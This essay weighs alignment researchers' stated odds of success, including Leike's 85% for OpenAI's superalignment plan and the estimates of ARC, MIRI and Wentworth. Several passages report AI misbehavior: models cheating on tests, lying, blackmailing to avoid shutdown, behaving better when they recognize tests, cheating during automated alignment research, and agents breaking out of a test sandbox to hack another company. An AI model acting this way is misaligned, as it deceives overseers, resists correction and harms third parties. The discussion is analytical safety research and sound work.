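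Going from 60% to 85% takes the odds from 3:2 to 17:3. Justifying that change requires new evidence nearly four times as likely if the plan would work as if it wouldn't. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between late 2022 and the interview, and they suggested that language models would become useful researchers. But OpenAI had released the model that beat a much larger one in January 2022, so Leike may already have taken it into account when he gave the 60% figure.

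All this evidence also came from systems that people could still supervise. Leike told Filan that training on human ratings wouldn't be enough for superintelligence, because it assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. A plan that was going to fail on superhuman systems could have looked just as good in 2023. New evidence therefore explains a rise in his confidence about the first step better than it explains a rise to 85% for the whole plan.

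Filan also had doubts about the first step. An AI that can do original alignment research has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems deceive people, which might already make it dangerous. If researchers could align a system like that, he asked, what problems would be left for it to solve? Leike replied that the system could work on small, well-defined tasks without having long-term goals of its own. It would first help align a slightly better version of itself, which would then take on harder problems.

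Filan also worried that AI systems trained to point out flaws in other systems' work might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to figure out. He wanted to train deceptive models on purpose and see whether the team's checks caught them.

Leike's fourth reason depends on how well people can judge alignment research. He gave peer review as an example of evaluation that is useful and takes little effort, though he admitted it isn't perfect. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed about many papers even though they were judging work in an established field. Leike told Filan that experts in alignment disagree a lot about which directions are promising.

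Leike told Filan's listeners that he had chosen the plan, was leading it and was hiring for it. Selection, motivation and the wish to attract recruits would all push his 85% figure up. We can't tell from the interview how much of the figure reflects these pressures and how much reflects the evidence, so none of this shows that it came from wishful thinking.

### The schedule and the promise to report failure

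Leike planned the four years by working back from mid-2027. By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated researcher, and most of the remaining work would be engineering. By mid-2026, the automated researcher would be mostly finished, assuming someone had built a capable enough model, and the team would spend the last year aligning superintelligence.

Apart from the planning fallacy, the deadline was not purely a forecast of how long the work would take. The team chose four years partly so that a solution would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. Like some of the trial timescales in White and Hind's interviews, such a deadline reflects when people need a result more than when they are likely to get it.

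Leike said that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public, and might then look for more time or change its approach. He thought failure would still be useful as evidence of how hard the problem is.

He also didn't want the team to be the only judge of its own success. He said it is easy to convince yourself of things "you're incentivized to be convinced of", so the team would have to convince other scientists and let independent auditors check its work. Leike was talking about whether a finished system is safe, but the warning applies equally to his 85%. In 2023 auditors couldn't test the automated researcher because it didn't exist yet, and the people who knew the plan best had bet their careers on it.

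### What the end of the team shows

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on aligning an automated researcher.

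The breakup ended this team's chance of meeting the four-year goal, but it doesn't refute the 85% estimate. Nobody had shown that the approach couldn't work, and some version of the plan could go ahead elsewhere. The team broke up for a reason Leike hadn't listed, since all five of his reasons were about the technical problem and not whether OpenAI would keep supporting the work. Kahneman's textbook team similarly didn't consider that the ministry might lose interest. Leike may have had private doubts about OpenAI's support, but he could hardly have discussed them on a podcast while he was recruiting.

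Someone who joined the team because of the 85% also needed an estimate of the chance that the team would still exist two years later. The breakup also made it unclear who would tell the public in 2027 if the goal had not been met.

### More optimistic, but without a number

In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but he didn't give a probability.

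Leike also admitted that he had been getting "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025. AI companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a result, and some of the new models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote a memo about this to his colleagues at Anthropic, but he now thinks the memo "didn't age well".

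He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Anthropic had also found that fairly simple additions to a model's training reduced behavior like blackmail to almost zero in its tests.

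New evidence explains this revision better than it explains the 2023 one. Leike says he became more worried after bad results and more hopeful after good ones, and a researcher who dismissed bad news probably wouldn't have written the memo. But without figures for either point, we can't tell whether he reacted as strongly to the bad results as to the good ones.

The audits are a weaker guide than they may seem. Leike calls them very imperfect, and Anthropic uses them to decide what to fix, so the scores could improve even if the problems that the audits miss stayed the same. Models might also behave better because they can tell they are being tested. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 good at recognizing tests, the model got worse at recognizing them and also behaved better. Leike concluded that the effect of recognizing tests is small compared with the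 progress, but said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

Leike's goal had also changed. In 2023 he confirmed to Filan that the four-year goal included aligning systems much smarter than people. In the 2026 post, he says his team's job is to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than to align superintelligence directly. He says that aligning superintelligence is unsolved, and he reports little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to grade, which include alignment research. He was probably answering an easier question than Filan's, so "most optimistic" may not mean that he would now answer Filan's question with odds above 85%.

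There was good evidence that the automated researcher was getting closer. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and had passed Anthropic's brainstorming interview for alignment researchers. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This shows that the models were useful, but the plan also requires people to trust the models' work when they can no longer check it.

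A commenter on the post doubted that automated research would correct its own mistakes. Human researchers catch each other's errors partly because different groups make different ones, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Agreement among a thousand copies may therefore provide little more evidence than one copy's conclusion.

### Hubinger and Barak

Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, had looked at much of the same evidence two months earlier and was worried by it. He published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, basing it on an internal document and thanking Leike for feedback.

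Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he thinks the problems that would make alignment hard haven't appeared yet. People can read what today's models produce and see whether something is wrong. The misaligned behavior found so far has also been easy to spot because the models often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, but a more capable model might hide them.

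In early 2024 he had given odds that each of three problems would turn out to be catastrophic, and in the post he updated the odds for one of them.

| Possible source of misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text makes a model misaligned by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long-term, real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | No new figure |

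If the three problems are independent, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges give a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first problem's probability from 7.5% to 3% reduces that only to 34%, because he had never expected most of the risk to come from that problem.

New evidence explains this cut well, since companies had trained much larger models on text without the problem appearing. Hubinger could also accept this evidence easily, because he and his co-authors had predicted in early 2023 that training on text would be fairly safe. He still worries most about long-term tasks, which he says companies have hardly begun to train models on. A pessimist could use that argument to dismiss any good news about current models, but Hubinger says researchers could test his view by training small models on such tasks, for instance running a business for profit, and seeing whether they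 become deceptive. His job was to look for problems, so he had as much of a professional stake in finding them as Leike had in the success of the automated researcher.

Hubinger calls the automated researcher "a very good plan", but he doesn't think it removes the need for people to work on the hard parts of alignment. Research will probably still depend heavily on people when the hard problems arrive. If they haven't studied those problems, they won't know what to ask the AI to do or whether it is doing it well. A race between companies may also leave too little time.

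Hubinger's remaining objection, which is close to a question Filan raised in 2023, is that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems. Leike replies in his own post that people will be able to read and understand what a researcher at their own level is doing. If he is right, the automated researcher is easier to align, and much of his optimism follows. If Hubinger's concern is justified, aligning the automated researcher may be nearly as hard as the second step.

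At OpenAI, Boaz Barak gave a mixed assessment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions. He thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. They still sometimes behave dishonestly, exploit loopholes in tasks and give in to people who try to trick them. He thinks the best news is that models rarely seem to scheme or collude, so companies can use models to monitor other models. If models started to do so, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were.

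Barak doesn't think current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects the research to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI will help but won't be "a magic bullet". He also expects companies to keep using AI for more important things in the meantime. He thinks alignment progress needs to speed up, and says this is the main aim of his research. His diagnosis supports the work he already does, as AE Studio's survey findings support its work, but he may well have chosen the work because of the diagnosis.

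Some people outside these companies also became more hopeful, which makes it less likely that insiders' hopes for their own programs explain the whole change. David Dalrymple gave his much lower estimate of extinction risk in the same month as Leike's post. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger AI systems had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. Much of what these outsiders know about the newest models comes from the companies, so their views are not fully independent.

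The computer scientist Stuart Russell, also cited by Transformer, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Technical optimism like Leike's is compatible with Russell's view.

### What happened later in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude as an automated alignment researcher. Claude tried to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. The score was how much of the gap Claude's method closed between the model's original performance and a perfect one.

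Claude made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Its best methods also worked on tests it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. That comparison was uneven in Claude's favor, because Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method for deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

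A second experiment came closer to Leike's plan, in which each model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

These results support Leike's claim that AI can automate alignment research where progress is measurable. But every task came with benchmarks, and no benchmark exists for aligning superintelligence, so the results don't show that AI can do the research he and Hubinger call unsolved. Anthropic notes that the tests are only stand-ins for real misbehavior and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test. The results also give some support to the commenter's worry about shared blind spots, since 98% of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy used the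 same published technique.

Anthropic found that Claude also tried to cheat, in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). Claude is known to have taken test answers from a remote system and picked out favorable results. Another Claude model checked the transcripts, and Anthropic is only "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating. Under Leike's 2023 schedule, a trustworthy automated researcher should have been mostly finished by then, but Anthropic had one that could do part of the job under supervision.

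The clearest evidence against relying on test scores also came that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, the agents were looking for information that would raise their test scores. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the testers had deliberately turned off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards and that badly configured test environments contributed.

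People inside a company can easily interpret such incidents in its favor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked that statement back. The explanation may be partly right, but a well-aligned agent should not break into other people's computers just because a test environment lets it. Van den Steen's model also predicts that people who chose a method and then saw it fail would explain the failure this way.

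The incidents make Leike's dismissal of his 2025 memo look premature, but they don't show that he was wrong about the improvement. Models could have become much better behaved on average and still do serious harm when people give them more freedom and more powerful tools. That would fit Barak's view that alignment was improving, but more slowly than the stakes were rising.

### Alarm in the autumn

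In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger then publicly agreed with him about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as saying there is an over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

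This figure may not mark a sharp turn towards pessimism, because it is hard to compare with his earlier ones. Those covered catastrophic problems from three particular sources, with no deadline, while the new one covers human extinction within ten years. His view of the timing had clearly changed. In a follow-up quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, a process that Anthropic had said was happening faster than it had thought. New evidence about speed is therefore the best explanation for his greater alarm.

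Others expressed similar concern that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the world would need powerful, aligned AI for defense but must not use that need as an excuse for recklessness. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned about extinction. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, found a small group of extreme optimists among leaders of alignment organizations, although their survey asked about general outlook rather than extinction.

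Several of these people work together and were responding to the same events, so their statements are not independent evidence. They may also have had reasons to overstate or understate the risk. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the warnings were marketing, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon, by contrast, claimed that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. If both are right about different people, an outsider can't correct for these biases without knowing which one applies to each speaker.

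Leike's view in January that alignment looks solvable is compatible with Hubinger's view in September that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve it for superintelligence. Leike's view is mainly about whether people can solve the problem, while Hubinger's is about whether they will solve it in time. The 85% and the 15% differ in the same way. Leike also warned in his post that automated AI research might leave little time to align superintelligence.

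A central objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, which the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) wrote in late November, is that the strategy would leave too little time for alignment research. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to build the most capable AI it can control before its rivals do, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 credits the strategy with a completeness that few other plans match, but expects the lead to be less than a month.

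A month could be enough if automated researchers work as fast as Leike hoped in 2023, when he told Filan they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. It probably would not be enough if they had to wait for long training runs or for people to check their results.

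## Odds stated by theory-led alignment groups

In August 2026, Paul Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of understanding neural networks. He called its agenda "an ambitious bet" and said he was "excited about our chances". He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

ARC, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the independent researcher John Wentworth all started with theory, hoping to find methods that would work on superhuman systems before anyone built one. None of them sells an AI product, so their stated odds serve as a comparison for those given by company researchers.

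### ARC's bet

ARC wants to calculate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Random tests are poorly suited to this because the worst behavior may be extremely rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, and measuring it would take roughly 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who understood this structure could test each condition separately, using about three million tests in all, and multiply the results.

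Real networks are far more complicated, so ARC hopes that software can build a mathematical explanation of a model while the model is being trained. The explanation might be as long as the model, and people might not be able to read it. Another program, the estimator, would use the explanation to work out the chance of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to reduce that chance.

Christiano gave several figures when he returned, and only one of them is the chance that ARC will succeed.

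| Claim | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| AI takes over | About the same |
| Everything a computation does has a good explanation | Very likely |
| Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior | Less than 50% |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete | About 10% |

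He said the first two figures were similar partly by coincidence. Existing methods could be good enough in principle, but companies could apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. The methods could also break down, and people could find a replacement in time. ARC aims to provide that replacement, so the 70–80% chance that existing methods hold up is not a sign of confidence in ARC.

The last three estimates are compatible. If the claim that explanations exist has a 90% chance of being true, and the claim that they are feasible to find then has a 40% chance, both are true 36% of the time. A 10% chance overall would give ARC about a 28% chance of turning those two facts into a working method before its time ran out. (The 90% and 40% are only illustrations.)

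Christiano also estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points. If success halved a 20% risk, the agenda's 10% chance of success would reduce that risk by one percentage point on average. But not all of that reduction would be due to ARC's current work, because the agenda might succeed to some extent without it.

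Someone who read only "excited about our chances" would probably have guessed a figure well above the 10% Christiano gave. He was excited about a small chance of a very large benefit. He was also hiring, and 10% is a modest figure to give potential recruits.

Christiano was much less modest when he compared ARC with other programs. He thought its approach was the most promising single backup plan and significantly more likely to work than the interpretability research that most resembles it, and he said very few other opportunities could compete with the next few years at ARC. He may be right, but the optimizer's curse affects low estimates too, and any inflation may be easier to find in his ranking than in his 10% estimate.

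### A critic who had worked there

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. He recalled that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. In a 2025 series of posts about the obstacles, he put the chance at roughly zero.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. When a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama", it is repeating a pattern in the text it learned from. ARC's software would have to accept such patterns without explaining them. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another such pattern, it would miss a model that was behaving well in order to deceive people. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the two cases, and he thought the team kept putting the question off.

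He also worried that the software would explain too much. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. Software that searched for the best explanation could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. Matolcsi compared the program to a bridge across the Atlantic, with one group laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

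His estimate has weaknesses too. He wrote that he had never fully understood the plan as Christiano and another senior colleague saw it. He also said the stakes were so large that if he gave the plan any higher chance just to avoid seeming overconfident, he would have to go back to working on it. He did say that roughly zero was his honest view, but this gave him a reason to want a low number, just as a founder can have a reason to want a high one.

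Matolcsi's departure probably raised the average estimate among ARC's staff, but outsiders can correct for that because he published his view in posts. ARC supported him while he wrote them and then publicized them on its blog.

A researcher still at ARC replied that the best case for its work was an intermediate goal, rather than the full plan or a lucky by-product. This goal was a formal theory of explanation that worked convincingly for neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. The researcher agreed that even this was daunting and, after more discussion, that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of unexplained facts. Matolcsi had given the full plan a roughly zero chance but thought the work had a decent chance of producing a useful technique, so the two were closer than the figures of 0% and 10–20% suggest.

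By the time Christiano answered the posts in 2026, ARC's plan had changed. ARC had once been willing to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aimed to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For instance, its estimator should predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone could by playing out many games. Only facts about the outside world, such as who Obama is, would still have to come from data. Christiano admitted that this made the agenda look much more ambitious, but he thought it moved the difficulty to the early steps, so ARC would succeed or fail sooner.

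### A goal that ARC can miss

ARC acknowledges that until 2025 it had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. It had earlier listed how to measure an explanation's quality among its unsolved problems. It had tried one practical comparison, on estimating the chance of rare outputs from small language models. A method inspired by ARC's agenda beat random sampling, but not methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare output.

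The new goal is to do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. If someone runs a model on *n* random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is:

expected squared error = variance of the model's output / *n*

With a variance of 1, sampling 10,000 runs gives a typical error of 0.01. ARC's estimator gets about as much time as those runs would take, and its error must be no larger on average. It also has to reason from the model's structure, so it can't assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. ARC expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

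By November 2025, ARC had matched sampling on several problems involving random quantities. These included networks with random weights, although it was still checking the proof. Its progress on trained networks was limited to two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. ARC called this setting fairly narrow and had not fully solved it.

In an overview ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, wrote that the group didn't fully understand any nontrivial example of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator. He wrote that continued failure on this would be "a huge red flag". He said the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what to align a model to. Work on detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons was mostly on hold, and he doubted that anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work. Christiano likewise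 said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

All this makes ARC's prospects easier to judge. ARC once said only that it would keep working on such problems until it became "more pessimistic about tractability" or grew enough to branch out. Christiano now says that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, or by August 2027. He also says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He hasn't named a result that would end the program, but these statements are much closer to a stopping rule than the earlier one.

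The stated odds don't seem to have risen with the progress. They were 10–20% before Matolcsi left and about 10% in 2026, even though 2025 had brought the fastest progress that one ARC researcher had seen since 2022. This may not be a downward revision, because the first range is Matolcsi's recollection of what several people thought, while the 2026 figure is Christiano's own and includes a deadline that had come closer.

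A public forecast looks more optimistic than ARC does. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26% in September 2025. But the question would resolve yes if the agenda itself failed and its by-products led to a substantial advance, or if Christiano publicly said the research had made one. This is a much lower bar than ARC's most ambitious goals, though the deadline is early. Very few people had traded on it, so the 26% is weak evidence of what outsiders think.

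### MIRI from agent design to policy

In 2017, the best-known research at MIRI, a nonprofit, was on "highly reliable agent design". The work was about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, for instance when it is part of the world it is reasoning about or lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. MIRI hoped that engineers who understood these basics would avoid fatal mistakes in designing advanced AI.

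Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he published his own estimates.

| Claim | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| A mature version would significantly help, with little other alignment research | About 20% |
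| A mature version would be very helpful, allowing for other alignment research | About 10% |

Dewey thought the 10% was the figure that mattered for decisions. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that a very promising agenda would have won more support from AI researchers outside MIRI. The figure was 10% rather than 20% because a rival approach, training AI systems to reason as people do, could make MIRI's work unnecessary. His view of that approach relied heavily on Christiano's writing.

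According to Dewey, at least Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI believed that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe without significant progress on many of these problems, and they knew of no alternative. Their view implies that the research is necessary, but not that it is likely to work. Dewey wasn't sure that he and MIRI disagreed much about whether the research would apply. They may have disagreed mainly about the alternatives, so his 25% doesn't show that MIRI's staff were overoptimistic.

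It was also unclear what success would mean. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for the agenda:

- It produces some useful knowledge, whatever else happens.
- It makes researchers less confused about what agents are, which they need in order to align one.
- It leads to a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system.
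- It leads to a theory precise enough to predict what any AI system will do, however people built it.

Someone could consistently give the first of these arguments a 90% chance and the last a 1% chance. All but the first include the claim that alignment is impossible without the research. Rice and Manheim found that supporters sometimes used more than one of the arguments or left it unclear which they meant.

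Dewey counted the enthusiasm of MIRI's staff as an extremely important point in the agenda's favor, and it raised the lowest estimate he was willing to give. The staff were thoughtful and knew the work well, but they had also chosen to join MIRI, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Outsiders' lack of interest wasn't decisive evidence against the agenda either. Dewey believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

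MIRI then became more pessimistic. In 2020 it announced that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had not worked out as hoped. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should at least try to fail with dignity. He dated the post April Fools' Day, but his other writing that year was just as bleak. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its remaining researchers on the theory of agents left that year to continue their work independently.

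MIRI spent many years on technical research and built its reputation on it, so its public conclusion that such research would probably not be enough is good evidence against the claim that groups always rate their own work highly. But a group may still overrate its current work while judging its old program fairly. In 2017 MIRI could be pessimistic about the world and still think its own agenda was the best available, and after 2024 its pessimism about research supported its new work on policy.

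We also can't infer from the move what MIRI had learned about agent design itself. AI had advanced quickly, and a sound theory is of little use if it is finished too late. The people who still wanted to develop the theory were the ones who left, so in this case departures would have lowered the organization's average opinion of the agenda.

Dewey's doubts look reasonable in hindsight. He thought the research was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017, and today's systems are neural networks, not designed from a theory of ideal reasoning. But his 20% and 10% estimates were conditional on the research reaching maturity, which it never did, so nobody can score them.

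### Wentworth's yearly plans

John Wentworth has published a post about his plan for alignment nearly every December since 2021. The original plan was to clear up the basic confusions about what agents and goals are, then use that understanding to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. In the first post, he gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate was that AI that could make the effort too late would arrive in 10–15 years.

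A year later he explained how he had reached the first figure. His gut feeling had been that the plan would take about eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. He then lowered his odds to "better than even" to allow for the planning fallacy and bad surprises. He judged that the first year had gone about as fast as his gut estimate, or slightly faster. That left seven years, and he was slightly more optimistic.

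Few researchers combine the inside and outside views this explicitly, but Wentworth's allowance may still have been too small. If his plan overran by as much as the student theses did, it would take about 13 years instead of eight, which is in the middle of his range for when time would run out. The plan would then have roughly a 50% chance of finishing in time, even if it was certain to work eventually. Kahneman's curriculum expert said that about 40% of comparable teams never finished. If the same were true of plans like Wentworth's, and those that did finish had a 70% chance of doing so in time, the overall chance would be 42%.

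The first year's progress is also weak evidence, because Wentworth judged his own research, and nobody can easily tell whether a third of a theory of agency is complete. He gave the most time to the step from theory to practice, which Dewey doubted MIRI's research would ever make.

By December 2024 he saw two possible timelines. His best guess was that the excitement about new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was overblown, in which case about ten years still seemed reasonable to him. If he was wrong, there could be far less time. A plan exactly on schedule would still have needed five more years, so a shorter deadline could greatly lower its chances even if the research had gone well.

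### Comparing the three

| | Own odds of success | Later movement |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 10–20% by one former researcher's account, then about 10% | Little clear change |
| MIRI | No figure, but a claim that the work was necessary | Far more pessimistic, then a move to policy |
| Wentworth | Better than 50% in 2021 | Slightly up in 2022, less certain about timing by 2024 |

Only MIRI clearly lowered its hopes, and it had never given a probability that anyone could check. Wentworth became slightly more hopeful after a year that he thought had gone well.

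Christiano's 10% is far below the 85% that Leike gave OpenAI's plan in 2023, as we'd expect if commercial pressure raises stated odds. But Wentworth had no company to promote and still gave his plan a better than even chance, and Hubinger is far gloomier than Leike even though they work for the same company.

The figures also refer to different things. Leike's 85% was for any version of a broad plan, with no deadline, while Christiano's 10% was for one group reaching a very demanding goal before its time runs out. Theory-led groups tend to aim for methods that would work even if things went badly, so they should expect to fail more often. They also attract people who already doubt that ordinary methods will be enough.

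Nonprofits also need to persuade people. ARC was recruiting when Christiano gave his 10% estimate, and MIRI has depended on donations. Donors who care about the size of the benefit may respond as well to a small chance of preventing a disaster as to a large chance, so a group that appeals to them has less reason to inflate its odds of success and more reason to stress the danger.

Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since all three groups chose to discuss their prospects in public. A fairer test would be to ask many companies and nonprofits how likely their own program is to meet the same standard by the same date.

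## How far to discount a group's stated odds

A research group's confidence is evidence that its program will work only if groups whose programs will fail are less likely to express the same confidence. Suppose a funder gives a program a 20% chance of working before hearing from its leader. Suppose also that leaders are highly confident in 70% of the programs that will work and 50% of those that will fail. Out of 100 such programs, 20 will work, and 14 of those have confident leaders. The other 80 will fail, and 40 of those have confident leaders. Only 14 of the 54 confident leaders are right, so a leader's confidence should raise the funder's estimate from 20% to only about 26%.

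If the shares were 75% and 25%, 15 of 35 confident leaders would be right, and the estimate would rise to 43%. The table also covers a field where almost everyone is enthusiastic, and shows what the funder should think if a leader admits to doubts.

| Confident leaders, programs that will work | Confident leaders, programs that will fail | Estimate if the leader is confident | Estimate if the leader has doubts |
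|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 75% | 25% | 43% | 8% |
| 98% | 95% | 21% | 9% |

In the enthusiastic field, a leader's confidence should barely change the funder's estimate, but a leader's doubts should cut it by more than half. The same reasoning applies to percentages. At NeurIPS, an author's estimate of 90% should have made an editor no more hopeful than an estimate of 50%, since the two groups of papers did equally well.

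The shares in the table are invented, and too few alignment agendas have finished for anyone to measure the real shares. A funder can still ask whether Dana would have sounded as confident if her last experiment had gone badly. If she would have, her confidence is weak evidence of how the experiment went.

The funder also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it has already read the test results that persuaded Dana, her confidence should count only for whatever else she knows. And if the 20% comes from the record of past programs whose leaders were all as confident as she is, it already reflects that confidence, and the funder should leave it there.

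### The case against discounting

Dana knows things the funder doesn't, and a large discount discards that knowledge. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health. Evaluators were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

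Li didn't think the bias was trivial. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she says that as a reviewer she would on average prefer the applicant who works in her own area, even though some better applicants from other fields would lose out. She told the American Economic Association that it is much harder to get experts' information without their conflicts of interest. Dana has more at stake in her own project than Li's reviewers had in other people's, so Dana's bias could well outweigh her expertise.

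People close to a subject aren't always more lenient or more accurate in judging it. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in which expert reviewers were harsher about work close to their own. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, a survey about repeating cancer experiments, forecasters with identified expertise had a worse Brier score than general ones (0.44 against 0.38). None of the experiments replicated, so always answering 66% and 62% would give those scores, which means the experts were only slightly more hopeful. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* tentatively suggests that expertise may help more in complex fields such as machine learning.

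Having a motive to make an argument doesn't make the argument wrong either. If Dana publishes a mathematical proof, anyone who can follow it can ignore her motives. They matter more if she reports that the detector caught nine lies in ten, since she chose which tests to run and which to report. They matter most when she says she expects the method to work on superhuman models, because then her listeners have little to go on except her judgment.

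Critics have motives too, and people who become known for criticizing a program probably thought poorly of it to begin with. Suppose 90% of critics would dismiss a program that will fail, and 75% would dismiss one that will work. A critic's dismissal should then lower the funder's estimate that the program will work only from 20% to 17%. A funder who discounts Dana's optimism because she needs a grant should also discount the alarm of a critic who raises money by warning about AI.

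The funder can fairly discount Dana's figure when it can't check her reasons and has some record of how far similar forecasts have missed. It should be willing to apply the same discount to a speaker it agrees with. But if it has read her argument, can't say which step is wrong, and still answers that of course she would think so, it is using her motive to avoid the argument. The funder can catch itself doing this by asking what Dana could have said that would have changed its mind.

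### Finding out why a figure is high

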